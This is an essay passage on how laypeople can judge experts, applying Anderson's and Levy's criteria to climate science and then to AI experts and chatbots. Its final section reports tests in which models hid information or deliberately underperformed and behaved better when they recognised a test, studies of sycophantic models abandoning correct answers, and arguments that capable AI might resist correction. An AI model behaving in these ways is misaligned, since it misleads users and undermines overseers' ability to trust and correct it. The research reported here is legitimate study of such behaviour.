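Most people hear about climate experts from journalists, and Anderson names misleading coverage as another reason they misjudge the consensus. She cites a study that found nearly 60 percent of climate articles in The New York Times and The Washington Post suggested uncertainty about whether climate change was happening or what caused it. The figure was 9 percent in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

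She attributes much of this to a professional norm of "balance", which leads reporters to pair a scientific conclusion with a contrary opinion, however weak the evidence for that opinion. Readers reasonably assume that journalists quote people who are worth hearing, so quoting a contrarian suggests that experts are divided, even if every sentence in the article is true. In an experiment Anderson cites, people who saw balanced reports were less likely to believe that the planet was warming, apparently because the reports made them think scientists disagreed. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker later found that such reports similarly lowered people's estimates of the consensus, especially among supporters of free markets.

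Newspapers have since improved. In 2021, Lucy McAllister and colleagues reported that about 90 percent of the 4,856 articles they examined, published in five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019, accurately represented the human contribution to climate change. But Petersen and colleagues found that contrarians can still be highly visible. Television and social media may also differ from newspapers.

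Anderson also worries that correcting a false claim can strengthen it. People may remember the claim and forget the correction, or become more certain of the claim because they feel attacked. The second effect now looks rare. In 2019 the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported that they had tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people more confident in the false claim. Anderson's advice to journalists is sensible either way. She wants them to state the facts first, mention a false denial only as a denial of those facts, and stop balancing the two sides where scientists overwhelmingly agree.

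#### Journalists as checkers

Journalists could go further and apply the criteria themselves, which would save thousands of readers from having to do it. A reporter who plans to quote an expert can take an afternoon to look up what the person has published, ask who paid for the work, and find out whether critics have objected. The article can then say how widely other experts share the view.

Journalists can also make checks that readers can't. Carbon Brief, for example, put questions to the scientists cited in the Energy Department's report. Few laypeople would have had the time to do this or received as many replies. But Carbon Brief took about two weeks to gather and publish the answers, and reporters who had to write on the first day could check little beyond credentials and the existing consensus.

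The arrangement also leaves readers to work out which journalists to trust. Anderson writes that some influential outlets, including Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, campaigned against the scientific consensus. Someone who trusts such an outlet will believe that it has already done the checking. Publishing the answers with the article would help, because a sceptical reader could then verify one, such as the subject of an expert's doctorate.

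### Political segregation and Anderson's remedies

The other cause Anderson names is political segregation. Americans increasingly live among people who vote as they do, and people who agree tend to become more extreme when they talk among themselves. In 1998, slightly less than half of both Democrats and Republicans said that the planet was warming. Ten years later, 76 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans said so. Anderson admits that neither segregation nor biased media explains why the gap arose. She attributes its origin to the industries and opponents of regulation whose interests the science threatened.

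Segregation also affects the web, and her claims about it are in some tension. She defends the web as a source by saying that rival camps link to one another's arguments, but in discussing segregation she says that partisan sites rarely link to opposing views. Both claims can be true of different sites. Someone who starts at Wikipedia will find the dispute laid out, but someone who starts at a partisan site may never leave it, so where citizens start matters more than her test suggests.

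Anderson's general remedy, which she takes from the philosopher John Dewey, is a more democratic culture. Besides changes in reporting, she suggests several steps:

- governments could include policies that appeal to different values, as Kahan proposed when he recommended nuclear power as a sign of respect for individualists;
- political websites could link to their opponents, and new sites could host discussions between them;
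- citizens with different views could meet for "deliberative polls", in which they hear experts and then talk face to face;
- people with standing in sceptical communities could explain the science, as the evangelical preacher Rick Warren might to conservative Christians;
- states could redraw electoral districts so that candidates need votes from both parties.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. A deliberative poll across the European Union increased support for major cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. This shows discussion can change minds about policy, but not that participants became better at judging experts. In the experiment on 13,000 Americans, a message about protecting the purity of American land had a large positive effect, which supports the idea of appealing to different values. In the attempt PsyPost described, researchers also tried to tailor messages to conservatives,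 but the messages failed. One difference is that these researchers were trying to change trust in scientists rather than beliefs about the climate.

Michael Fuerstein questioned whether Anderson's climate case was typical and suggested that many citizens don't care about the truth and spread falsehoods to serve their interests. Anderson accepts that demagogues do this but doubts that citizens in general would under fully democratic conditions. She calls her proposals speculative because, when she wrote, psychologists knew more about what biases people than about how to prevent bias. The later experiments provide some evidence on whether short messages can prevent it, but much less on her larger reforms.

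### AI-written answers

Anderson based her claim that the checks are easy on what a simple Google search showed in April 2010. Someone who runs the same search today may read an AI-written summary above the links, and many people ask a chatbot instead. These tools make some of her checks easier, because a layperson can ask for the subject of a scientist's doctorate, or for the main surveys of scientific opinion, and get an answer in seconds.

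In 2024, Jannis Bulian and colleagues, many of them at Google, published an assessment of how several AI systems answered varied questions about climate change. The systems did considerably better on presentation than on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty. This matters for laypeople, who can recognise clear writing much more easily than they can notice a missing qualification. Newer systems have since replaced those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current answers. The study also covered climate questions in general and did not specifically measure how well the systems described the consensus.

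Anderson trusted Wikipedia partly because its contributors correct one another and cite published work. AI-written text does not necessarily have these safeguards. A chatbot's answer has no public history of edits, and two people who word a question differently may get different answers. Some systems provide links, and a layperson who opens them can still carry out Anderson's checks, but one who reads only the answer has to trust its description of the experts.

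Another difficulty is that AI-written encyclopedias look like the source she recommended. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, which is written by its chatbot, Grok. According to news reports that compared the two encyclopedias' articles on climate change, Wikipedia described the consensus on human-caused warming as nearly unanimous, while Grokipedia gave prominence to critics who say that literature reviews exaggerate the agreement by how they classify papers. Those critics have a reasonable point about papers that take no position. But a reader who saw only their criticism would not learn that surveys of climate scientists, which do not classify papers, found almost the same level of agreement.

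In 2010, people with different politics who searched for "global warming" would probably have reached the same Wikipedia article. Now they can choose among rival encyclopedias and chatbots, so the segregation that Anderson saw on partisan websites can extend to reference works.

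## Whether applying the criteria already requires expertise

Levy argues that whenever a dispute lasts, laypeople can't use any of Goldman's and Anderson's criteria well without either expertise of their own or a source they already have good reason to trust. Their position is similar to that of a reader choosing between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, who can't settle the choice by looking it up in either of them.

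### Levy's argument

Levy accepts that the criteria describe reliable experts and that people already use them. His argument is about people who do not know whom to trust, or who trust the wrong side. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Credentials, honesty, good answers to critics and independent agreement are all signs of a reliable expert.
2. In a lasting dispute, each side either appears to have these signs or can explain why it lacks them.
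3. To decide between the sides, a layperson has to answer a further question, such as whether the scientists in the majority rely too much on one another.
4. Answering that question reliably takes expertise in the field, or in how different fields relate.
5. A layperson who answers it anyway is at least as unreliable as a scientist who passes judgment on someone else's field.
6. The criteria therefore can't tell a layperson in doubt which side to trust. They can only extend trust from sources she already accepts to new ones.

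Climate contrarians fit the second premise well. They have recruited people with real credentials, put forward skilled debaters, accused mainstream scientists of having their own incentives, and blamed groupthink for the consensus. Levy also thinks easy disputes don't last, because if a criterion could settle one, "we'd already have used it by now". But a dispute can also last because people never apply the criteria, which is closer to Anderson's view.

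Levy supports the fourth premise with the example of independence. Scientists constantly depend on one another. The average number of authors per paper has risen for a century, and one author often can't repeat another's part of the work. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust, and would doubt a hypothesis that conflicted with it. A layperson therefore learns little from hearing that climate scientists defer to their colleagues. She needs to know whether they defer too much, and the right amount varies between and within fields.

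Funding raises a similar difficulty. Tobacco companies paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The findings could be correct and still mislead the public about which causes mattered. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why this money was corrupting when government grants for medical research are not.

### Epistemic trespassing

The fifth premise relies on the idea of epistemic trespassing, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne made prominent. It means judging a question in a field where one lacks expertise. Levy applies the term only to experts who reach a conclusion from their own assessment of the evidence. A physicist who studies the ocean data alone and declares the oceanographers wrong is trespassing, but one who repeats their findings or asks them a hard question is not. Levy calls trespassing a "defeater", meaning that anyone who learns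 that a judgment came from it has reason to stop relying on that judgment, even if it is true.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend judging questions outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need a refined sense of whom to defer to and how. McIntyre and McKitrick, for example, were outsiders who found a real statistical flaw in the hockey stick graph, but other researchers had to work out how much it mattered.

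Levy argues that a layperson does something equivalent to trespassing when she decides whether climate scientists are independent enough or whether an outsider's skills transfer. She can't trespass in his strict sense, because she has no field to leave. The philosopher Johnny Brennan classed William Happer as a trespasser but asked how a novice was supposed to know that. Levy thinks it is even harder to know because Happer is a physicist and climate science draws on physics. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also holds that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

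The comparison with trespassing is the weakest part of Levy's argument. A layperson using Anderson's method judges evidence about people, not evidence about the climate as a trespassing physicist does. Similarly, a juror can learn that one side paid a witness without doing forensic science. Levy needs to show that each check turns into a question about the science, and he is more convincing about some checks than others.

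### Extending trust

Levy presents his view as a correction to Hardwig and Goldman. All three agree that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert. On Levy's reading, Hardwig thinks that someone who trusts the right experts is lucky, because she has no good reason for choosing them. Goldman points out that Hardwig first called such trust "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. Goldman hoped that the criteria could supply the missing reasons and so distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly.

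Levy thinks people do have reasons for trusting particular experts, but that these reasons start from trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities has a reason to trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts the Heartland Institute has the same kind of reason to trust the speakers at its conferences. Both people pay attention to credentials, so telling the second person to check credentials won't help. Levy similarly compares Fox News viewers with New York Times readers. Few in either group look up an expert's record, and both rely on a caption or introduction from an outlet they trust.

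*Misplaced trust in expertise* supports this view, arguing that many people hold debunked beliefs because they trust the wrong experts, and that a general loss of trust in experts only partly explains such beliefs. One of its examples is Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in medicine and later promoted false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. The paper calls competent people who systematically give unreliable advice "rogue experts". They would pass a check of their qualifications, and the paper considers them perhaps the most dangerous kind of expert for a novice.

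The philosophers Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer accused Levy of "radical skepticism" about whether novices can learn from experts. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), he replies that they misread him. He accepts that people gain knowledge from experts and that this knowledge is rationally justified. He denies only that the criteria can justify it without relying on earlier trust.

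### Whether every check needs the same expertise

Each check contains an easy question, which a layperson can usually answer, and a harder one that a contrarian can raise in reply.

| Check | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Has this person published research in the field? | Did hostile reviewers keep out better work? |
| Honesty | Did someone with a stake in the answer pay for the research? | Did the money change the findings? |
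| Responsibility | Did the expert reply to a published objection? | Was the reply any good? |
| Consensus | What share of climate scientists agree? | Do they defer to one another too much? |

Anyone with a list can count a person's publications, but judging whether a whole field defers properly takes years of experience in it. In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, Harris (2024) similarly thinks that climate data are obscure to laypeople, but that anyone can see why people with ties to the fossil-fuel industry might promote denial. He adds that conspiracy theories can distort how people see experts' interests.

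Levy could answer that the easy questions matter only if the hard ones have reassuring answers. If climate scientists all copied one another, a survey of them would be worthless. But a layperson doesn't need to be certain that they are independent. Even if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their agreement is meaningless, she can still learn a good deal from it. Levy shows only that the checks can't give her proof, not that they are useless.

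Some of the knowledge needed for the hard questions may also be teachable. Slater, Huxster and Bresticker, in *Understanding and Trusting Science*, propose that scientific literacy should include an understanding of science as a social process, so that people can recognise when the scientific community deserves to be treated as an authority. Such teaching might have helped readers of the East Anglia emails to recognise ordinary talk between colleagues, though it would not qualify anyone to say whether glaciologists defer too much to physicists.

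In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann argues that the consensus check is circular. Agreement is good evidence only when it is among experts, so a layperson must already know who the experts are. He proposes that laypeople presume working scientists are at least minimally competent, because science normally selects trained people and makes them compete. They should drop the presumption if they learn that a science has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did when the state enforced Trofim Lysenko's false theories. This rule is sensible for most people, but it won't persuade a contrarian who thinks climate science has already failed in the same way, so it doesn't refute Levy's main point.

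Other philosophers have proposed additional criteria, such as humility and open-mindedness, which anyone can seemingly recognise. Harris argues that unreliable people are often better at appearing humble and open-minded than real experts are. An expert who has heard a bad argument many times may dismiss it curtly and look closed-minded.

Brennan, who describes his optimism as "reserved", wants laypeople to assess themselves as well as the experts. He thinks that people with wrong opinions most need Anderson's criteria and are least likely to use them correctly. For example, a person could ask whether she would accept the same credentials from someone on the other side. Many people in the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues would have failed that test. The question is useful because it requires no knowledge of climate science, but someone can answer it honestly and still be wrong about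 which institutions deserve trust, as Levy would expect.

### What distrust of a source does to the checks

Laypeople rarely carry out the checks themselves. They read that a survey found 97 percent agreement, or that an inquiry cleared a scientist, and they have to trust whoever reports it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that trust.

Suppose the probability of favourable findings on every check is 0.6 if the mainstream is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Such findings multiply the odds that the mainstream is right by 60. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the source would report favourable findings whatever the truth, the probability of a favourable report is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72 if the mainstream is right, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.307 if it is wrong. The report therefore multiplies the odds by only about 2.3.

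| Chance that the source would say the same either way | Odds multiplied by | Confidence of someone who began at 50% | Confidence of someone who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 98% | 87% |
| 1% | 30 | 97% | 77% |
| 5% | 10 | 91% | 54% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |

Better checks can't make up for distrust of the source. Even if the findings were infallible, a report from the source with the 30 percent chance could multiply the odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This illustrates Levy's point numerically. Two people can read the same report, reason correctly, and end up at 87 and 21 percent because only one of them trusts the source.

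The calculation also suggests an answer to Levy. If two sources report the same favourable findings, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting them whether or not they are true, the odds rise by a factor of about 6.4. With three such sources, the factor is about 17. A layperson can therefore gain considerable confidence without fully trusting any source, as long as she doesn't distrust them all for the same reason. Someone who distrusts the IPCC might still believe ExxonMobil's internal papers, or Roy Spencer when he accepts that carbon dioxide probably caused most of the recent warming.

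This works less well in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an echo chamber, a community whose members learn to distrust outsiders. If a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that all the outside sources are colluding, she learns no more from a hundred of them than from one. Nguyen argues that people can become trapped like this without being lazy or malicious. In subjects where it takes expertise to recognise expertise, people with mistaken beliefs will choose advisers who share and reinforce their mistakes. To get out, they need a test that doesn't depend on anyone's expertise, such as whether a repaired car starts.

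### Whether past predictions offer a way out

Old forecasts are the nearest thing to such a test in climate science. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures measured after each was published, and found that ten matched.

A projection can miss because the model is wrong, or because its makers guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. Hausfather's team therefore also compared projected and observed warming for a given increase in heating from greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade, but the heating grew only two-thirds as fast as its makers had assumed. If the world then warmed by 0.2°C per decade, the forecast was wrong, but the model correctly related warming to heating. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections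 matched observations. James Hansen's 1988 forecast was too hot partly because he did not foresee how sharply countries would cut their use of ozone-destroying gases.

A layperson can follow the first comparison on a graph, but the second requires estimates of the heating, so she has to trust the people who made them. The second comparison is a fair way to judge a model's physics, though a contrarian might call it moving the goalposts. The first is fairer for judging whether the forecasts came true.

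Mainstream climate scientists' predictions have also been less reliable for quantities other than global surface temperature. The IPCC accepts that models have overestimated warming high in the tropical atmosphere, a discrepancy that John Christy has long emphasised. In 2022 Hausfather and several other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that some of the newest models warm too fast. A model's success in predicting the global average temperature doesn't show that it can forecast rainfall in one region.

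#### Forecasts of cooling

Some contrarians have made forecasts that anyone can now check. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet the British climate scientist James Annan $10,000 that the world would be cooler in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003. The later period was warmer. Don Easterbrook, an American geologist, predicted in the 2000s that the world would cool for the next few decades, but it has kept warming.

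These failures count against the people who made the forecasts, but not against Christy or Spencer, whose own satellite record shows warming and who dispute its speed and seriousness. Anyone can also collect an opponent's worst predictions. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge specialist in sea ice, said in 2012 that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer ice within about four years, and it did not. A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing forecasts that is set before anyone looks at the results. Hausfather's team searched the literature for early projections that met set requirements, which is better than picking famous examples.

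#### The dispute over the temperature record

The bet with Annan worked because the two sides agreed in advance to use American government temperature data. People who think scientists have manipulated such data would not accept the result, so Levy doubts that track records can settle the matter.

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, tried to answer them. He had doubts about the existing records, and set up the Berkeley Earth project, partly with money from the Charles Koch Foundation, to reanalyse the thermometer readings. Anthony Watts, a blogger who argued that badly placed weather stations exaggerated the warming, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Muller found. That October, the project reported land temperatures very close to those in the earlier records. Watts rejected the finding, objecting that the team had publicised it before peer review and had analysed 60 years of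 data when he thought 30 were appropriate. Muller changed his mind, and wrote in 2012 that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

Levy's account fits Watts, who stopped trusting the project after seeing its results. It fits Muller less well. He distrusted the record at first but accepted it after checking it, although as a physicist he had skills most people lack. His work gives laypeople who share his doubts a source they have less reason to suspect.

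Scientists' adjustments to the old readings are another test of the charge of manipulation. Over the whole period since 1880, the adjustments reduce the global warming trend, mainly because they correct for early sea temperature readings that were too low. Sailors measured the temperature in buckets of water, which cooled before they could read the thermometer. Someone who wanted to exaggerate global warming would probably not have corrected for this, but a layperson has to take somebody's word for the effect of the corrections.

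A few climate records come from people who are not climate scientists. Since 1917, people in Nenana, Alaska, have bet on the minute when the river ice will break up each spring, and the ice now tends to break up earlier than it did a century ago. One river is weak evidence about the global climate, but the gamblers had no reason to falsify the dates.

Checking predictions against what happened therefore partly solves the problem. It can help a person who doubts climate models but accepts temperature measurements. It can't yet test forecasts for later this century, and Harris notes that many climate predictions are too complex or too long-term for laypeople to assess.

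The political theorist Melissa Lane argued in 2014 that when experts are uncertain, second-order assessment is not enough and citizens have to engage with the content of experts' claims. Her argument would apply better to the economic damage from warming than to its cause. Levy would presumably call such engagement trespassing. But a voter can understand that a forecast depends on an assumption about future emissions, and ask what happens if the assumption changes, without claiming a modeler's expertise.

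### Building better trust

Levy concludes that philosophers should try to improve the conditions in which people trust instead of looking for better criteria. When societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers by reputation, governments passed laws and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar institutions for information, so that reliable news reaches more people and real experts are more visible than charlatans. Helen De Cruz, whom Levy describes as somewhat more pessimistic than other writers on the novice/expert problem, argues that people accept or reject scientific claims partly to belong to a group. She considers changing the message, the messenger and the environment.

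Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, see the appeal of improving the epistemic environment, which Levy also defends in *Bad Beliefs*. They object that it is still irrational to defer uncritically to authority. The Energy Department's 2025 report gives their objection some force, because a citizen who had simply learned to trust official sources would have had no reason to question it. Levy himself warns that governments and companies could abuse the power to decide which sources people see.

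Robin McKenna raises a related doubt about Anderson's hope of reconciling science-based policy with democracy, arguing that some ways of winning public acceptance for such policies would be undemocratic. He is less worried than many philosophers about targeted "science marketing", which he thinks can preserve people's ability to think for themselves and may even help it.

Rules that force institutions to disclose information carry less of this danger than rules that promote approved experts. For example, the American law on advisory committees led to the release of emails from the five people who wrote the Energy Department's report. Their supporters and critics could both read the emails and decide for themselves whether to believe them.

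## Using the criteria on AI experts and AI systems

Anderson's method works well on the cause of global warming because nearly all climate scientists agree about it. AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so laypeople have no comparable majority to follow. Laypeople also have to decide whether to believe AI systems, which often give better answers than their users could but have no doctorate or career to look up.

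### Experts who disagree about AI's dangers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. In December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years. Bengio warns that people could lose control of advanced systems. LeCun thinks these fears are far-fetched.

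Hinton and Bengio worry that a very capable system would find that gaining control helps it reach almost any goal, and that nobody has a proven way to prevent this. LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether engineers will be able to correct their mistakes before a system can resist correction.

All three men rank at (h) in machine learning, so credentials do not distinguish them. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on economics, security and politics, where none of them ranks nearly as high. Specialists in those subjects can claim collateral expertise, but nobody has done research on a technology that does not exist yet.

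Laypeople can't settle the disagreement by looking at the experts' interests either. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun worked for Meta for over a decade, then started his own AI company. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation to develop safer AI, which depends on donors who take the risks seriously. Many other researchers work for AI companies or own shares in them. Oil companies stood to gain from doubt about climate science, but an AI company could gain whether or not people believe AI is dangerous. Playing down the danger may keep regulators away, whereas warnings can make a product sound powerful and lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

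In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their statement is weaker evidence than the confirmation by ExxonMobil's scientists that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Both look like testimony against the speakers' own interest, but the AI companies went on attracting investment and building more powerful systems.

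Both sides also answer their critics. Bengio and LeCun debated each other publicly in Toronto in June 2023, and a layperson watching would have seen both men respond to objections. The audience's vote moved by only a few points.

#### What the surveys show

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

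The answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put the date at 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The specialists come out ahead on Anderson's ranking, but the superforecasters do better on Goldman's test of track record.

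The specialists' later record is slightly better than the superforecasters'. The specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress. In the institute's 2026 survey, the two groups were much closer on timing. Assuming that human-level AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Their agreement on timing is little evidence of how dangerous such systems will be.

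Under Anderson's rule, a layperson should suspend judgment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the surveys show that experts really do disagree about it. The disagreement does not just reflect whom producers invite to debates. But suspending judgment does not mean assuming that the risk is zero. If half the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and the other half at 20 percent, the average is about 10 percent. For most other dangers, a risk that high would justify expensive precautions.

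#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Like the IPCC's assessments, it reviews published research and does not recommend particular policies.

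The IPCC has assessed climate change since 1988, and governments approve its summary line by line. The people who wrote the AI report had full control over its content. This protected it from political bargaining, but it also means that its conclusions do not commit any government. They also had less settled research to draw on, since AI systems change quickly and much of the evidence comes from the companies that build them.

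The AI report describes the disagreement about loss of control without resolving it. A layperson can therefore rely on the report where it describes agreement, for example that criminals already use AI for fraud, and suspend judgment on the rest. Bengio, the report's chair, takes a side in the dispute, which is a reason for some caution, but the objection would be stronger if the report had left out his opponents' view.

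### Which checks apply to an AI system

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to answer questions. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) asks when anyone should believe what chatbots write. Each check for human experts has a rough counterpart for chatbots.

| Check | Human expert | AI system | Main weakness |
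|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Degrees and research | Benchmark scores | Skill at one task may not carry over to a similar one |
| Honesty | Funding and past statements | Developer's interests; deception tests | A system may behave differently in a test |
| Responsibility | Replies to critics | Correcting mistakes without abandoning right answers | Many systems give way to the user |
| Consensus | Agreement among experts | Agreement among models | Models make the same mistakes |
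| Track record | Past predictions | Answers that someone can check later | Developers keep replacing their systems |

### Benchmark scores as credentials

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model tested answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly. Someone who needs help with Colombian law can use this result to choose a model, much as they might use exam results to choose a lawyer.

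A lawyer's exam result is also some evidence of skills that the exam didn't test, because people usually learn them together with the tested ones. AI systems' abilities are less even. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", where a model can do impressively on one task and fail unexpectedly on a closely related one.

People can reasonably test a human source by asking about something they already know, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where theirs did. Magnus argues that this test can easily mislead them about chatbots. When he asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a well-known argument about values in science, the answer could be quite good. But when he asked about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, ChatGPT said in one exchange that it was named after William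 James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. His example comes from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer systems can look such things up, but users still cannot assume that a good answer to one question means the next will be good.

Developers also choose which scores to publish, and test questions can leak into a model's training text. The most useful scores come from outsiders who keep their questions secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that no credible, independent body assesses whether AI answers on subjects such as the news deserve trust, and that academic benchmarks measure narrow things such as how often a model refuses to answer. The paper proposes its own assessment system, which creates an incentive to find that gap.

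### Developers' interests and deception tests

An AI company has a stake in whether users like its chatbot's answers about sea levels, even if it has no stake in what those answers are. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers tend to benefit when flattery keeps people using a system, while the users bear most of the risks.

Honesty is harder to define for the AI system itself. Magnus argues that someone can be sincere only if what they say could differ from what they believe, and that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. He calls their output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of language produced without concern for truth.

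Researchers can test AI systems for misleading behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, put models in situations where they could pursue a goal by hiding information or deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 percent of the tests before special training and in 0.4 percent afterwards. However, the trained model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement. Laypeople therefore face the problem that a model that behaves well in tests may behave worse in ordinary use.

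Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's advertisements with its internal papers. A language model's closest equivalent to those papers is its "chain of thought", the intermediate text that many models produce before an answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn that this text may not show how the model reached the answer, and that users often see only a summary of it. They think it can still make the system look like an expert who has reasoned carefully, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. That advice seems too strict, because a reader who finds a mistake in the displayed arithmetic has learned something useful whether or not the model relied on that arithmetic.

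### Whether a model holds to a right answer

Anderson's check on responsibility is meant to identify people who ignore good objections. AI systems often have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests this with engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The researchers gave each model a student's correct solution and the student's claim that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 96.5 percent. But the commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time on problems they had already solved themselves, with rates ranging from 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

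A plausible argument is harder to resist than a bare claim. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions with a convincing justification reduced models' performance by 34 percent on average, compared with 11 and 7 percent for two other kinds of wrong suggestion. The researchers took the justifications from mistakes that models had made on the same exercises. The result resembles Anderson's second whale example, in which the denier invents a relevant reply and a layperson can't tell that it is false.

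*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that AI models accepted wrong answers more often, and became more confident in them, when the supposed endorser was more senior, such as a professor rather than a high-school student. If a user mentions a doctor's mistaken opinion in a question, the model may therefore appear to confirm it.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recorded sycophancy rates at or near zero for recent models on simple questions, although the samples were small and the researchers thought the questions had become too easy. In longer conversations, however, *FIGS* (2026) found that eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them more likely to respond coldly to people who needed sympathy. Results also depend on how researchers phrase an objection. *Are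 You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that moving the user's wrong answer could reverse the difference between two models.

A layperson who objects to an answer and sees the model give way needs to know how often it gives way to correct objections and how often to wrong ones. Suppose a model gives way to 90 percent of correct objections and 12 percent of wrong ones. When it gives way, the odds that the objection was correct rise by a factor of 7.5. If it instead gives way to 60 percent of wrong objections, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, so its giving way is weak evidence that the objection was correct. Tests that report only how often models give way to wrong objections therefore provide just one of the two rates the user needs.

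### Agreement among models

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can easily ask several other chatbots. This is more useful when the models make different mistakes, but recent studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, which was worse than the best single model. Weaker models made the vote less accurate, but if their mistakes had been independent, they would mostly have cancelled out. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a layperson would not have known which one.

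Other researchers have estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for dependent experts, the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so they were wrong on 15 percent of the items where they succeeded or failed together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

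Better models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time in one collection of tests, and that more accurate models had more similar errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used three copies of the same model to work out what members of a team believed. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time, and a single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 percent. But three copies of the weaker model were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of the stronger one to only 1.11, so asking the stronger model again uncovered hardly any of its mistakes.

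Shared errors also affect numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same items when estimating unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had correlations of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Averaging more models could not remove the error they shared.

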